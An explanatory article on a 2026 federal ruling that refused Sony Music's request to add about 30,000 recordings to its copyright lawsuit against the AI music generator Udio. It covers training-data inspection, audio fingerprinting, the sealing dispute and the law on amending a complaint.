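# The ruling that kept 30,000 more recordings out of Sony Music's lawsuit against Udio

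## The parties, the lawsuit and the legal terms

On June 29, 2026, Alvin K. Hellerstein, a federal district judge in Manhattan, refused to let Sony Music expand its copyright lawsuit against Udio, a company whose artificial intelligence (AI) service generates music on request. Sony had wanted to increase the number of recordings in the suit from 333 to 30,442, as MLex reported in *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026). The judge held that such a large change, made near the end of the exchange of documents, would prolong the case and delay an answer to its central legal questions. He left Sony free to sue over the other recordings in a separate case, which Sony filed three weeks later.

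### Udio and how it makes music

Udio is the trading name of Uncharted Labs, Inc., which is based in New York. A team of former researchers from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind launched the service on April 10, 2024. Co-founder David Ding was chief executive at the launch. By July 2026 another co-founder, Andrew Sanchez, held the post, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

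Udio users type a description of the music they want, which can include a genre, a theme, the direction of a story or full lyrics. Within seconds Udio returns two audio files, and the user can rework either one with a "remix" function. Paying subscribers can also upload a recording as part of the request. This account comes from Sony Music Entertainment's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the second lawsuit, and Udio describes the service in much the same way. Udio's *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to Complaint* (2024) gives the example of a request for early-1980s synth-pop with an upbeat tempo and a somber feel, which yields such a track after some refinement by the user.

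The service was free at first, with a limit of 600 files a month. In May 2024 Udio added subscriptions, from $10 a month for 1,200 thirty-second clips to $30 for 4,800. About two months after the service launched, the record companies said it was reportedly producing ten files a second, or 864,000 a day. The comedian King Willonius used Udio to make "BBL Drizzy", the producer Metro Boomin sampled it, and Drake recorded over the sample. Udio's lawyers cited this example in 2024 to show that the tool helps people create, and Sony's lawyers cited it in 2026 as evidence that Udio's output competes in the same market as ordinary records.

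A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than hand-written rules for composing. Training sets the values of those parameters. Sony's complaint describes training as a series of steps. Engineers gather training data, which is a very large number of audio files with information about each one. They remove what they do not want, put the rest into a standard format and encode it so the model can process it. They then run the encoded audio through the model and adjust the parameters until its output follows the patterns in the examples. When a user later asks for a jazz song about New York, the software generates new audio from the associations between those words and patterns of sound that training left in the parameters.

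The two sides disagree about what the finished model retains of the original recordings. Udio maintains that the model stores no copies, only statistical information, such as how a drum beat tends to differ between country and hip-hop. The record companies replied in UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025) that the model is "overfitted", meaning so closely adjusted to its training data that it sometimes reproduces parts of it. This dispute has limited bearing on the lawsuit because the companies allege that the infringement takes place earlier, when recordings are downloaded and encoded. Both steps make copies, whatever the model retains afterwards. Udio has admitted that it took audio from YouTube for training and obtained some of it with a downloading tool called YT-DLP.

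### Recordings, songs and the list in a complaint

A recorded song carries two copyrights. One protects the song itself (the notes, chords and lyrics), and music publishers usually own or administer it. The other protects the sound recording, the particular performance captured in audio, and usually belongs to a record label. If two bands record the same new song, there are three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording. Unrelated companies can own the song and the recording. Universal claims Frank Sinatra's recording of "My Way", for example, while two unrelated publishers, BMG and Concord, appear to hold the rights in the song. Spotify has hundreds of other recordings of it. Every work in Sony's case against Udio is a sound recording.

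The right in a recording is also narrower than the right in a song. When Congress extended federal copyright to sound recordings in 1971, it protected only the actual sounds on the record. A new recording that imitates an old one, however closely, does not infringe the recording copyright. This rule let Taylor Swift re-record her early albums while someone else owned the originals. It also explains why the record companies complain at length about how much Udio's output resembles their records, yet stated that they were not presently alleging that the output itself infringes, unless discovery showed that it recaptures portions of the original sound. They are suing over the copying that Udio did to train its models.

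A US civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what it says the defendant did and which laws that broke. In a copyright case, the plaintiff normally attaches a list of works, known as the asserted works. The plaintiff must prove that it owns each recording on the list and that the defendant copied it. The list also determines how many works count towards statutory damages, the sums per infringed work that a copyright owner may claim without proving an actual loss. Recordings not on the list are not considered for either purpose, even if everyone agrees that the defendant used them. The plaintiff may revise the complaint freely for an early period, but later changes generally require the defendant's consent or the court's permission, known as leave to amend.

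The defendant responds to the complaint with an answer, and the parties then begin discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, data and testimony. Discovery was especially important here because Udio's training data was not public. Once the relevant facts are established, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the material facts are not in real dispute. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings to Udio lawsuit* (2026) reported that both sides were expected to seek summary judgment on whether the training was fair use.

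Fair use is a defence in US law that permits some copying without a licence. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Udio argues that copying is fair use when it happens inside a technical process that the public never hears and serves to make new, non-infringing music. Sony argues that the process produces substitutes for its records. Udio's lawyers wrote in August 2024 that the training data "presumably included" recordings owned by the plaintiffs, so there was little doubt that Udio had used major-label music. The open questions were which recordings it had used and whether using them was lawful.

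### From three record companies to one

The first lawsuit began on June 24, 2024, when twelve companies sued Udio in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Two of the companies belonged to Universal, three to Sony and seven to Warner, the three groups that dominate recorded music. The same groups also sued Suno, a rival AI music service. The Recording Industry Association of America, the industry's trade body, announced both cases at once, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024).

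At that point the labels had not seen the training data. Before suing, they had accused Udio of copying, and the company had replied that its data was competitively sensitive and a trade secret. So they looked for evidence in Udio's output, using requests that hinted at a famous record and included some of its lyrics. One such request, "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", together with lyrics from the Temptations, produced a track titled "Sunshine Melody". According to the labels, it had the same chords as "My Girl", and its melody and backing vocals were very similar.

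Udio answered that the test cannot establish that a particular recording was in the data, because a matching tune points only to a song, which may exist in hundreds of recordings. That objection is fair for any single track, but it did little to help Udio's wider position, because Udio conceded in the same document that many Universal recordings were probably in the data. In 2024, the labels therefore had good grounds to believe that Udio had copied their catalogues on a large scale, but no reliable way to list all the recordings it had copied.

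In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), the labels described the attached list, Exhibit A, as a "non-exhaustive, illustrative sampling" of what Udio had copied, and said they intended to expand it "at an appropriate time". The list had 1,670 entries against Udio, compared with 662 against Suno, if the count in ciplawyer.cn's *Music labels sue AI companies Suno, Udio for US copyright infringement* (2024) is right. The article calls the entries songs, as press coverage of the case often does, but the labels were suing over recordings.

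The labels revised their complaint on October 6, 2025, and added a claim of circumvention, which means getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The measure here was YouTube's encryption of the addresses of its media files. Hellerstein declined to dismiss that claim in April 2026. The labels again described the list of recordings as illustrative and repeated that they intended to expand it later.

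Universal then settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license its music for a new AI service. Warner settled on similar terms in November, nearly a week before it announced a deal with Suno on November 25, according to the case summary in Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. When a copyright owner settles, its recordings leave the lawsuit along with its claims, because the remaining plaintiffs cannot enforce someone else's copyright. That left Sony Music Entertainment and two of its subsidiaries, Arista Music and Arista Records, with 333 recordings.

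By the 2024 count, the 333 recordings are what remained after 1,337, four fifths of the original list, had been removed. Some coverage treats 333 as the starting number. *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs* (Todd, 2026), for example, refers to "the initial 333". The 333 are Sony's share of a sample that three companies drew up before any of them could look at the data, so they don't show how much of Sony's music Udio used. Sony says it controls rights in well over a million recordings, which makes the 333 fewer than one in three thousand of them.

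### Udio's licences and Sony's refusal

Udio continued to sign licences during Sony's lawsuit. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, reached a deal in January 2026, and the music publisher Kobalt followed in April. In June the National Music Publishers' Association, the US publishers' trade body, announced an agreement that its president, David Israelite, called the first industry-wide licence with a major AI music company. He added that Udio had accepted that it needs permission from publishers and labels. Believe, a distributor for independent artists and labels, had also signed by early December 2026. Together, the deals cover copyrights in both songs and recordings. Udio's planned service with Universal and Warner was due in 2026, reportedly under the name Starstruck, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music moves to add more than 30,000 copyrighted recordings* (2026).

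Sony is open to licensing music to AI companies. Rob Stringer, the chairman of Sony Music Group, told investors in mid-2025 that the company had engaged with more than 800 companies on AI products and related technology, and promised to share all the resulting revenue with artists and songwriters. When Sony joined Spotify and the other major labels in an AI venture in 2025, Stringer called direct licensing before a product's launch "the only appropriate way" to build one. Udio did not meet that condition, since it launched in April 2024 and signed its first major-label licence eighteen months later. This probably explains Sony's refusal to settle with Udio, but that is an inference, because Stringer was describing the Spotify venture.

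In the second lawsuit, Sony's lawyers argued that the licences Udio has signed prove that a working market for training licences exists and that Udio knows it needs permission. This argument uses the other companies' settlements in Sony's favour, because harm to a market for licences can weigh against fair use under the fourth factor. Music Business Worldwide interprets the strategy as a bet that a court ruling will set the standard for the whole industry, whereas Universal and Warner preferred to negotiate one. Udio accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly over music.

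Sony and Udio had not settled by early December 2026. When Sony filed the second lawsuit in July, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026) described Sony as the only major label without a Udio deal. On December 7, *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) still described Sony as the only major label suing Udio. It also reported that, in the first lawsuit, Udio had until December 18 to hand over a sample of its users' requests and the music generated from them.

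## How Sony identified its recordings in Udio's training data

On April 25, 2024, two weeks after Udio's launch, the record companies sent Udio a letter demanding that it stop using their recordings and provide a complete list of the material it had used to develop its models. According to Sony Music Entertainment, Udio refused to give any information about the source or content of its training data. Nobody outside Udio could compile the list, because there is no way to look up a model's training files in the finished model.

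The labels' tests of Udio's output were a poor substitute, because each one targeted a single famous record and most of Sony's recordings are far harder to recognise. According to Sony Music Entertainment's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026), the labels collected twelve Udio tracks containing portions of Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". Together, those twelve tracks supported one entry on the list.

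In August 2024, Udio conceded that its data "presumably included" the labels' recordings, but it did not name any. In the same document, Udio told the court that the case was not a "whodunnit," that it had preserved all the data, and that the labels could "comb through" it once discovery began. Sony needed titles for its list of asserted works and would have to search the data to find them.

### The inspection protocol

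AI companies guard their training data, but courts in copyright cases have ordered them to disclose it because it can settle whether copying took place. The usual compromise is a training data inspection protocol, a set of rules that lets the other side examine the data without taking it away. Lawyers adapted these protocols from the rules for inspecting software source code. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) describes the typical terms. Only people cleared for the most confidential category of documents may take part, sometimes after signing a non-disclosure agreement. They work on a standalone computer in a secure room, where they can take notes and request printouts but cannot copy the data directly.

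Udio and the labels agreed on a protocol of this kind, and Hellerstein issued it as a court order in March 2025, nearly nine months after the first lawsuit began. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, reported the order in *Judge Hellerstein order re stipulated training data inspection protocol* (2025). Udio (2026) later summarised the terms. All the training data is for "attorneys' eyes only", a designation that normally prevents the opposing company's executives and staff from seeing it. Inspection takes place in secure rooms, on designated computers without internet access, and copies may leave the rooms only in limited circumstances. The rooms were in the office of Udio's outside lawyers.

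Working through the files by hand in that room was impractical. Rao and Crudo report that in an earlier case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs gave up a search for one of their works in one dataset because it was going to take more than six hours. At that speed, searching for 333 titles would take 83 days. The Udio protocol let the labels use a faster method, analysing the files with Audible Magic, a commercial service that identifies recordings by their sound.

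### From audio files to a list of works

Audible Magic uses audio fingerprinting. The software reduces a recording to a fingerprint, a compact mathematical summary of its sound, and compares that with a database of fingerprints from recordings that copyright owners have supplied. This works better for music than comparing the files themselves. Compression changes the data, so a copy downloaded from YouTube will rarely match a label's master digit for digit. But the copy sounds much the same, so the fingerprints should still match.

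Sony routinely sends its recordings to Audible Magic. In April 2025, Udio and Audible Magic announced a partnership to fingerprint the tracks that Udio's users generate and check them for infringement. That would make it awkward for Udio to dismiss Audible Magic's fingerprinting as unreliable.

Sony made fingerprints of the audio files in Udio's training data and sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic for comparison. It then reviewed the matches and chose which recordings to sue over. Sony's complaints describe these steps but don't date them. A fuller account exists for the parallel lawsuit against Suno in Massachusetts, where Universal and Sony are the plaintiffs. The same law firm represents the labels in both cases, and the same witness, Daniel Delorey, gave a declaration about the inspection in each, so Sony probably followed much the same procedure with Udio.

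The work on Suno's training data had two stages, according to UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). The labels' experts first fingerprinted each audio file in the data. They had to do this inside the secure room, and it took two trips totalling two weeks, beginning on November 3, 2025. From November 25 to January 2, 2026, they compared the fingerprints with Audible Magic's database.

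The raw results would have shown Universal and Sony which of their competitors' recordings Suno had used. Suno objected, and the two sides agreed on a filter. The experts and the labels listed the companies that had supplied recordings to Audible Magic, and the experts then anonymised every match that did not belong to the plaintiffs. The labels received the filtered results on January 15. Each match came with the recording's artist, title and International Standard Recording Code (ISRC), which identifies a particular recording, and the name of the company that had supplied it.

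Sony then had to connect the Suno matches to copyright registrations, largely by hand. It picked out recordings it believed it had registered and gathered the registration certificates for their artists. For each certificate, it looked up the recording's ISRC in its internal database and compared that code with the one in the match.

Recordings made before February 15, 1972 needed a separate check because they come under a different part of federal law. The owner files a schedule of these recordings with the Copyright Office instead of registering them, and can claim statutory damages once the office has indexed them. As a last step, Sony removed any recording for which its US rights had clearly expired or otherwise ended. It has told the court in New York that every recording on its list against Udio has either a registration certificate or a filed schedule, so it must have made a comparable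 check for that list.

### What a match shows

A fingerprint comes from one recording, so a match indicates that Udio had a copy of that recording. This is much stronger evidence than an output with a familiar tune, which could come from any version of the song.

Sony also cites a 2010 ruling against the file-sharing service LimeWire as judicial recognition that Audible Magic is reliable. But in the fuller quotation that UMG Recordings gave in the Suno case, the court called fingerprinting in general the most effective available means of filtering content, and mentioned Audible Magic as one vendor. That statement compares fingerprinting with the other filters of 2010 and doesn't measure how often a match is wrong. Sony's account of its own search includes no error rate.

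Audible Magic records who supplied a recording, but the supplier may not own the US copyright. In its own case, Suno (2026) argued that the labels must still produce the agreements with artists that gave them their rights. Sony's final check in that case also suggests that a match does not establish ownership, because it removed recordings that were matched to a Sony company but that Sony could not sue over in the United States.

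Sony must also show that a commercial release matched to Udio's training data is the recording it registered. A label that registers a recording deposits a copy with the Copyright Office, and Hellerstein ordered the labels to produce those copies. According to Udio (2025), which opposed the labels' attempt to change the order, the labels had proposed relying instead on publicly available recordings, the same ones they give to Audible Magic.

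A match also reveals little about what Udio did with a file. Sony alleges that Udio trained its models on only a portion of the audio it collected. If the inspected data included the rest, Udio may never have trained a model on some of the matching files. This is a limited problem for Sony, since it is suing over the copying itself and separately objects that Udio has kept the files as a permanent library. A fingerprint also can't establish where Udio obtained a file, which matters for the claim about downloading from YouTube.

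The search could also have missed recordings. Audible Magic can recognise only what copyright owners have supplied, so a file without a match may still be a copyrighted recording.

### Reconciling the counts

Sony reported "hundreds of thousands" of matches but chose to sue over about 30,000 recordings. The larger figure is ambiguous because the second lawsuit refers in one paragraph to hundreds of thousands of copyrighted works and in another to hundreds of thousands of audio files that matched Sony's recordings. There could be fewer works than files, because Udio could have downloaded the same recording more than once, for example from an official video and a fan's upload. If there are at least 200,000 distinct recordings, the second lawsuit covers at most about 15% of them.

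Sony said it had grounds to sue over every match but had selected a subset to keep the case orderly and reach the main issues quickly. The labels also selected a subset in their case against Suno, where they found millions of matches and sought to sue over 61,026 recordings.

The smaller figure differs across three filings. Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), dated May 22, gives 30,442 as the number of works the new complaint would assert. The proposed complaint filed with the motion gives "approximately 30,304", and the second lawsuit, filed in July, gives 30,117.

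The figure of 30,442 is almost certainly the new total, including the 333 recordings already in the case, rather than the number Sony wanted to add. Without those 333, 30,109 recordings remain, only eight fewer than Sony listed in July. If all 30,442 had been new, Sony would have had to drop 325 of them in two months. The proposed complaint also had a single expanded list, which would have replaced the old one. The lawyers made the figure easy to misread by referring to "these additional works" in the next sentence, and press coverage repeated the wording, including Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* (2026).

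Udio's law firm, Latham & Watkins, has circulated a description of the request as adding more than 30,000 new works to the initial 333. That is consistent with a total of 30,442, which would include 30,109 new works.

The figure of 30,304 is harder to explain. It is 138 below the number in the motion, so it doesn't come from subtracting the 333. Some reports repeat it, but it originated in Sony's own document and is most likely left over from an earlier draft. The extra eight recordings in the second lawsuit may reflect similar corrections. These discrepancies don't change the scale of Sony's request, which was for about 91 times as many recordings as the case already had.

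### The dispute over the size of the dataset

The total number of audio files in Udio's training data remained secret. Sony learned the number from the inspection and included it in its May 22 filings, but redacted it from the public versions because Udio considered it confidential. In Sony Music Entertainment's *Notice of Motion to File Redacted Proposed Amended Complaint* (2026), its lawyers reserved the right to object to the secrecy.

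On June 1, Udio asked Hellerstein to keep the number sealed. Suno had made the same request in Massachusetts a few days earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Suno, Udio asks court to seal*. Udio wanted to seal only the total, and did not concede that Sony's figure was accurate. It accepted that the public's right to know which recordings Sony had found outweighed its own commercial interest.

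Udio's chief executive, Sanchez (2026), gave the commercial reason in *Declaration*, writing that competitors could compare the number with the size of their own datasets and work out how many files they would need to build a competitive music model, which would save them research and development costs.

Hellerstein granted the request. But on June 3 he cancelled his order and allowed the parties to argue the matter in the ordinary way, Music Business Worldwide reported.

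Sony's lawyers responded on June 8 with Sony Music Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026). They argued that the public has an especially strong right to see complaints, and that Udio had only speculated about harm that disclosure "could" cause. They wrote that the cases Udio relied on involved source code and detailed training methods, whereas a single total discloses nothing about how Udio built its models. They also noted that Udio had mistakenly asked to seal a second figure, the number of recordings Sony had identified in the data, and was withdrawing that part of its request.

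Sony has the stronger argument about harm. Suno had stated in 2024 that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, so Udio's competitors already had a rough idea of how much data a successful music model uses. Sony's claim that the total number of recordings matters to fair use is less convincing, at least under the third factor, which concerns how much of each work a defendant copied, not how many works. But the total would let the public estimate how much of Udio's data came from Sony.

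Udio also argued that the total was irrelevant to the claims already in the case, citing a decision in which a court had refused to unseal a proposed complaint after rejecting it. This argument became stronger in June, when Hellerstein rejected Sony's proposed complaint three weeks after Sony's response. The court does not appear to have ruled on the sealing request after that. When Sony filed the second lawsuit on July 20, it left out the total and stated that all the discovery material it referred to was already on the public docket.

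## Sony's request to amend and the judge's refusal

On May 22, 2026, Sony asked Hellerstein for leave to amend its complaint to add the new list of recordings. It needed his permission because the period for amending freely had ended almost fourteen months earlier. He refused 38 days later, mainly because of the effect a much larger case would have on Udio and the schedule. The procedural rule that applies determines how much weight a judge can give those concerns and how much a plaintiff who asks late must explain.

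### The rules for changing a complaint

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil lawsuits in federal courts, a complaint becomes harder to change as a case goes on. Once the period for amending without permission ends, Rule 15(a)(2) requires the plaintiff to get either the defendant's written consent or the court's leave, which the judge should give freely "when justice so requires". The judge may also set a final deadline for amendments. A plaintiff who misses it must also show good cause for changing the schedule under Rule 16(b). Federal courts in New York look mainly at the plaintiff's diligence, that is, whether it could have met the deadline with reasonable effort.

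The Supreme Court explained the more generous standard in *Foman v. Davis* (1962). A woman had sued for a share of her father's estate, saying he had promised not to make a will if she looked after her mother. The trial judge dismissed the case because the promise was only oral, then refused, without giving a reason, to let her amend her complaint to seek payment for the care instead. The Supreme Court held that a judge needs a reason to refuse an amendment. Its examples were undue delay, bad faith, repeated failure to fix a problem in earlier amendments, undue prejudice to the other side, and futility, meaning the new claim would fail anyway.

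Prejudice has a narrower meaning here than harm, and a larger potential bill for the defendant is not normally enough to block an amendment. Under *Block v. First Blood Associates* (1993), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, a judge asks whether the change would force the opponent to spend significantly more on discovery and trial preparation, significantly delay the end of the dispute, or stop the opponent from suing in time in another jurisdiction. The last of these was not a concern for Udio. The court added that delay alone does not justify a refusal, but the longer a party waits without explanation, the less prejudice its opponent has to show.

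In *Sacerdote v. New York University* (2021), the Second Circuit explained when each rule governs. The good-cause requirement applies only after a date past which the judge will permit no amendments, not after a date that merely ends the period for amending without permission. In its motion, Sony Music Entertainment quoted the case management plan, the court's schedule for the lawsuit, as allowing amended pleadings "without leave of the Court until March 25, 2025". On that wording, Sony could still ask for leave after March 25 under the ordinary standard, and it based its motion on Rule 15(a)(2) alone.

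This was an advantage for Sony because, under Rule 16(b), it would first have had to account for the fourteen months before the judge would consider whether the change was fair to Udio. The labels had also amended the complaint once since the March date, in October 2025, to add the circumvention claim. The date had therefore not ruled out all changes, though a new legal theory about the same recordings is a much smaller change than adding 30,000 recordings.

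### Sony's arguments and Udio's answers

Besides changing the list of recordings, Sony Music's *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026) added seven Sony companies to its section on the parties, including LaFace Records, Ultra Records and Sony's US Latin division. The opening page also names Interscope Records and Zomba Recording Corporation, but neither has an entry in that section or appears in the second lawsuit. Interscope is a Universal label and Universal had already settled, so its inclusion is probably a drafting error.

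Sony's lawyers described the expanded list as a sample, as they had the original, so Hellerstein had no assurance that 30,442 would be the final number.

Udio objected within about a week, and Music In Africa's *Sony moves to expand Udio lawsuit with 30 000 recording claim* quoted from its response. Udio had filed a formal opposition brief by June 7, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs opposes Sony Music's motion to file Second Amended Complaint* (2026). The early response already covered most of Sony's arguments.

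Sony first argued that it had been diligent, telling the court that it identified the additional recordings only once it had access to Udio's training data. The timing partly supports this. Hellerstein issued the inspection protocol in March 2025, and the period for amending freely ended on March 25, so Sony had no realistic chance of searching the data in time. Its diligence over the next fourteen months is harder to judge without dates for its search.

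In the parallel case against Suno, the labels needed about six and a half months to get from the first fingerprints to a motion. They blamed Suno for the late request, writing that "the cause of any delay was Suno's ongoing refusal" to provide its data, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* reported.

Udio replied that the labels had been willing to name recordings in 2024 without any discovery, so they could not now blame discovery for the late list. Udio's lawyers wrote that Sony's "delayed efforts" could not "excuse blowing up the schedule at this late date".

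A plaintiff may plead facts that it reasonably expects discovery to confirm, and Udio's concession of August 2024 gave Sony grounds to do so. Sony could have listed several thousand of its best-known records then and later removed any that Udio turned out not to have. But the labels said that they had compiled the original lists through "a highly manual and burdensome process", according to Complete Music Update's *Judge should block major label attempts to expand track lists* (2026). A list of 30,000 guesses would also have made both sides exchange paperwork about recordings that Udio may never have copied. Sony has a good excuse for the short list of 2024 but a weaker one for its delay after March 2025, unless Udio obstructed the inspection or the matching took far longer than it did with Suno.

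Sony next argued that the amendment would not be futile because there was "no question" that it had a viable claim for direct infringement. This was the easiest part of the motion. The claims over the new recordings rested on the same alleged copying as the old ones, and Udio had filed an answer to the original infringement claim in 2024, which moved the case into discovery.

Udio correctly argued that Sony could not add so many works without meeting the legal requirements of ownership, registration and validity for each one, but this does not make the claims futile. A claim is futile if it would fail even with its factual allegations accepted as true, and Sony had alleged that every recording had a registration or a filed schedule. Udio's argument is better understood as a warning about workload, since Sony would have to prove ownership of each recording.

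Sony argued that it would be more efficient for one court to deal with all the recordings together, because the same underlying facts applied to them. Udio countered that the new complaint would "effectively start discovery over from scratch" for tens of thousands of works and several new parties.

How Udio collected audio, how it trained its models and whether that was fair use are largely common questions, and Udio would not have to produce its engineering records again for each new recording. Ownership, however, is a separate question for each recording. A ruling on 333 recordings would answer most of the common questions anyway, which weakens Sony's argument for a single case. A single case would save work mainly afterwards, if Sony won and a court had to work out damages for all the recordings.

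Sony argued that the amendment would not prejudice Udio. It said the change would require "at most" extending document production, which was then due to close on June 26, five weeks after the motion. Sony could also argue that the request could hardly have surprised Udio, because both earlier complaints had warned of a longer list.

Five weeks was not enough. In the Suno case, Universal and Sony took about four months to file a motion after they had the filtered matches, and they spent much of that time checking their own rights. Udio would then have needed time to examine the results. Its lawyers estimated that the amendment would delay a decision on fair use by several months, which seems more realistic than Sony's forecast.

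Still, the schedule had already changed before Sony's motion, at least once with both companies' agreement. In May 2025, Hellerstein granted a joint request to extend document production to July 25 of that year, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported. When Sony filed its motion, the deadline was eleven months after that date.

Sony also proposed a compromise in which Hellerstein would allow the amendment but stay ownership discovery on the new recordings until both sides had filed their fair use motions. This would have postponed most of the new work while the lawyers prepared their arguments on fair use, the central issue.

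The pause would have ended when the two sides filed their motions, before Hellerstein decided them. Udio might then have spent months examining who owned 30,000 recordings while the judge considered an argument that, if successful, would make that work pointless. A pause until the fair use ruling would have been a stronger offer. Even then, Udio could have asked why the recordings had to be added to the case before anyone needed to do anything with them.

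### Hellerstein's reasons

Music In Africa expected the dispute to come up at the status conference scheduled for July 10, but Hellerstein ruled on June 29.

The judge wrote that adding the recordings so late would mean much more production and review, lead to new disputes and "materially alter the scope of the case", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026). In another passage, which Todd reproduced, he wrote that the amendment would expand the lawsuit "dramatically" and considerably prolong it. He also found that it would harm Udio by "delaying the resolution of the legal questions at the heart of this matter". Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) quoted his conclusion that the change would "substantially prejudice" the company.

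The reported passages describe the effect on Udio in the terms used under Rule 15. More production and review, and a later resolution, correspond closely to the first two questions in *Block*. A judge applying the good-cause standard would ordinarily begin with whether Sony had been diligent. Hellerstein very probably applied the more generous Rule 15 standard, which Sony had chosen, and still found enough prejudice to refuse.

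The most concrete finding concerns production and review. Most of the ownership documents would have had to come from Sony, which had volunteered to produce them. But Udio's lawyers would have had to review them, because Udio could not be expected to accept 30,000 ownership claims unchecked. The amount of work depends on the number of recordings, which gave Hellerstein a reason to treat this request differently from a routine late amendment, even one that raised a new legal theory.

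The history of the case also supported his prediction of further disputes. Udio and the labels had already fought over the Copyright Office deposit copies and, that same month, over whether to keep a single number secret. Their disagreements over who owned 333 recordings might well recur with a list 91 times as long, though many would probably concern whole groups of recordings. One ruling on what documents Sony must produce for a typical album could settle the matter for thousands of tracks.

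A change in scope is less persuasive as a separate reason. Every substantial amendment changes the scope of a case, and Rule 15 exists to allow such changes. The change supports refusal here because it would cause the extra work and delay that Hellerstein had already identified.

Delay was probably the decisive concern. Udio's main defence is fair use, and if it succeeds, Sony's claim over the copying of the 333 recordings fails and the court doesn't need to calculate damages for it. Udio therefore had an interest in getting a decision on fair use before the case grew, and so did Hellerstein, since both sides were preparing to ask him for summary judgment on it. Latham & Watkins, which also represents Suno, argued in the Suno case that after two years of discovery its client was "entitled to a timely consideration of its fair use defense", Music Business Worldwide reported. Suno later told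 its own judge that Hellerstein had accepted this kind of argument for Udio. Suno wants the same result, but its description is consistent with what Hellerstein himself said about the legal questions at the heart of the case.

Hellerstein's reported reasons leave two of Sony's arguments largely unanswered. They include no finding that Sony was careless or that it held the recordings back as a tactic. This is not necessarily a flaw, because a judge can accept that a plaintiff was diligent and still refuse an amendment that would be unfair to the defendant. But diligence affects how much prejudice the defendant must show. Under *Block*, Udio would have to show more if Sony had explained its delay well, and the reported passages do not include Hellerstein's assessment of that explanation.

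The more serious gap in Hellerstein's reported reasoning concerns the proposed pause. Most of the extra production would have been about ownership, so postponing it would have removed much of the immediate delay. Even with a pause, the amendment would have prolonged the proceedings, as Hellerstein said, because the work would still have to be done if Udio lost on fair use. But his concern about delaying the central legal questions is weaker, because he could have extended the pause until after the fair use ruling. He is not reported to have explained why that would have failed to protect Udio.

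One possible explanation is that Sony offered to postpone only discovery about ownership, while fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the works. Udio might have asked for sales and licensing figures for the new recordings before filing its motion. It might also have argued that market harm looks different across 30,000 recordings, many of them obscure, than across 333 that the labels had picked themselves. The strength of this argument would depend on whether Sony meant to prove harm recording by recording or across the market as a whole.

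Hellerstein recognised that Sony has the right to stop infringement of all its copyrighted works and to recover damages for them, but wrote that "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". Sony Music Entertainment quoted both statements in its second complaint and presented the new case as consistent with the ruling.

The remark also partly answers Sony's efficiency argument, since Hellerstein was prepared to accept a second case in exchange for a faster answer in the first. It makes the refusal easier to defend, because a judge who is supposed to allow amendments "when justice so requires" would need much stronger grounds for a refusal that ended 30,000 claims. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so in June 2026 Sony could still bring a separate case over any copying since the middle of 2023, well before Udio launched. The remark is a general statement about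 Sony's rights and does not settle whether other rules would block a second case.

Hellerstein did not rule on infringement or fair use. He did not find that Udio had copied the additional recordings lawfully, that Sony had failed to show it owned them, or that the fingerprint matches were unreliable. The claims over the 333 recordings continued unchanged, as did the claim that Udio had circumvented YouTube's protections. The refusal kept the case smaller, which Udio hoped would lead to an earlier decision.

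Sony had little reason to appeal when filing a new complaint was much quicker. A party can normally challenge a refusal to allow an amendment only after the final judgment, and an appeals court overturns it only if the trial judge misused his discretion or applied the wrong law.

### Would a smaller or earlier request have succeeded?

The first lawsuit began with about 1,670 recordings, if the 2024 count is right, and Udio faced a list of that size until Universal and Warner settled in late 2025. Sony's request would have brought the case to 30,442 recordings, about eighteen times as many as Udio had originally prepared for. Sony's list had 333 recordings, so it could have added 1,337 and only restored the case to its original size. A request for 300 more would have been just as late and would have nearly doubled the list, but the resulting case, with 633 recordings, would still have been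 less than two fifths of the original size.

Most of Hellerstein's reasons would have been much weaker if Sony had asked to add only 300 recordings. Producing and reviewing documents for that many would have been a familiar task, and the expansion would not have been dramatic. Udio could still have objected that Sony had waited too long, but under *Block* delay is not enough unless it prejudices the other side. Hellerstein would probably have granted leave, perhaps with a few extra weeks for documents. But such a small request would have done little for Sony, which wanted the case to reflect the scale of the copying and the resulting damages.

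A motion for all 30,442 recordings a year earlier, in May 2025, is harder to assess. Document production was then due to end in July, so the request would again have come about two months before the scheduled close. It would also have come only two months after the inspection protocol, and Sony would not have had time to search the data unless it worked much faster than the labels did with Suno.

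October 2025 is a more realistic date for comparison. Sony would have had its list around then if it had started searching as soon as the protocol was in place and had worked at the pace of the Suno search. The labels amended their complaint that month anyway. If they had attached the longer list, Sony could have shown that it had moved promptly, and summary judgment would have been further away.

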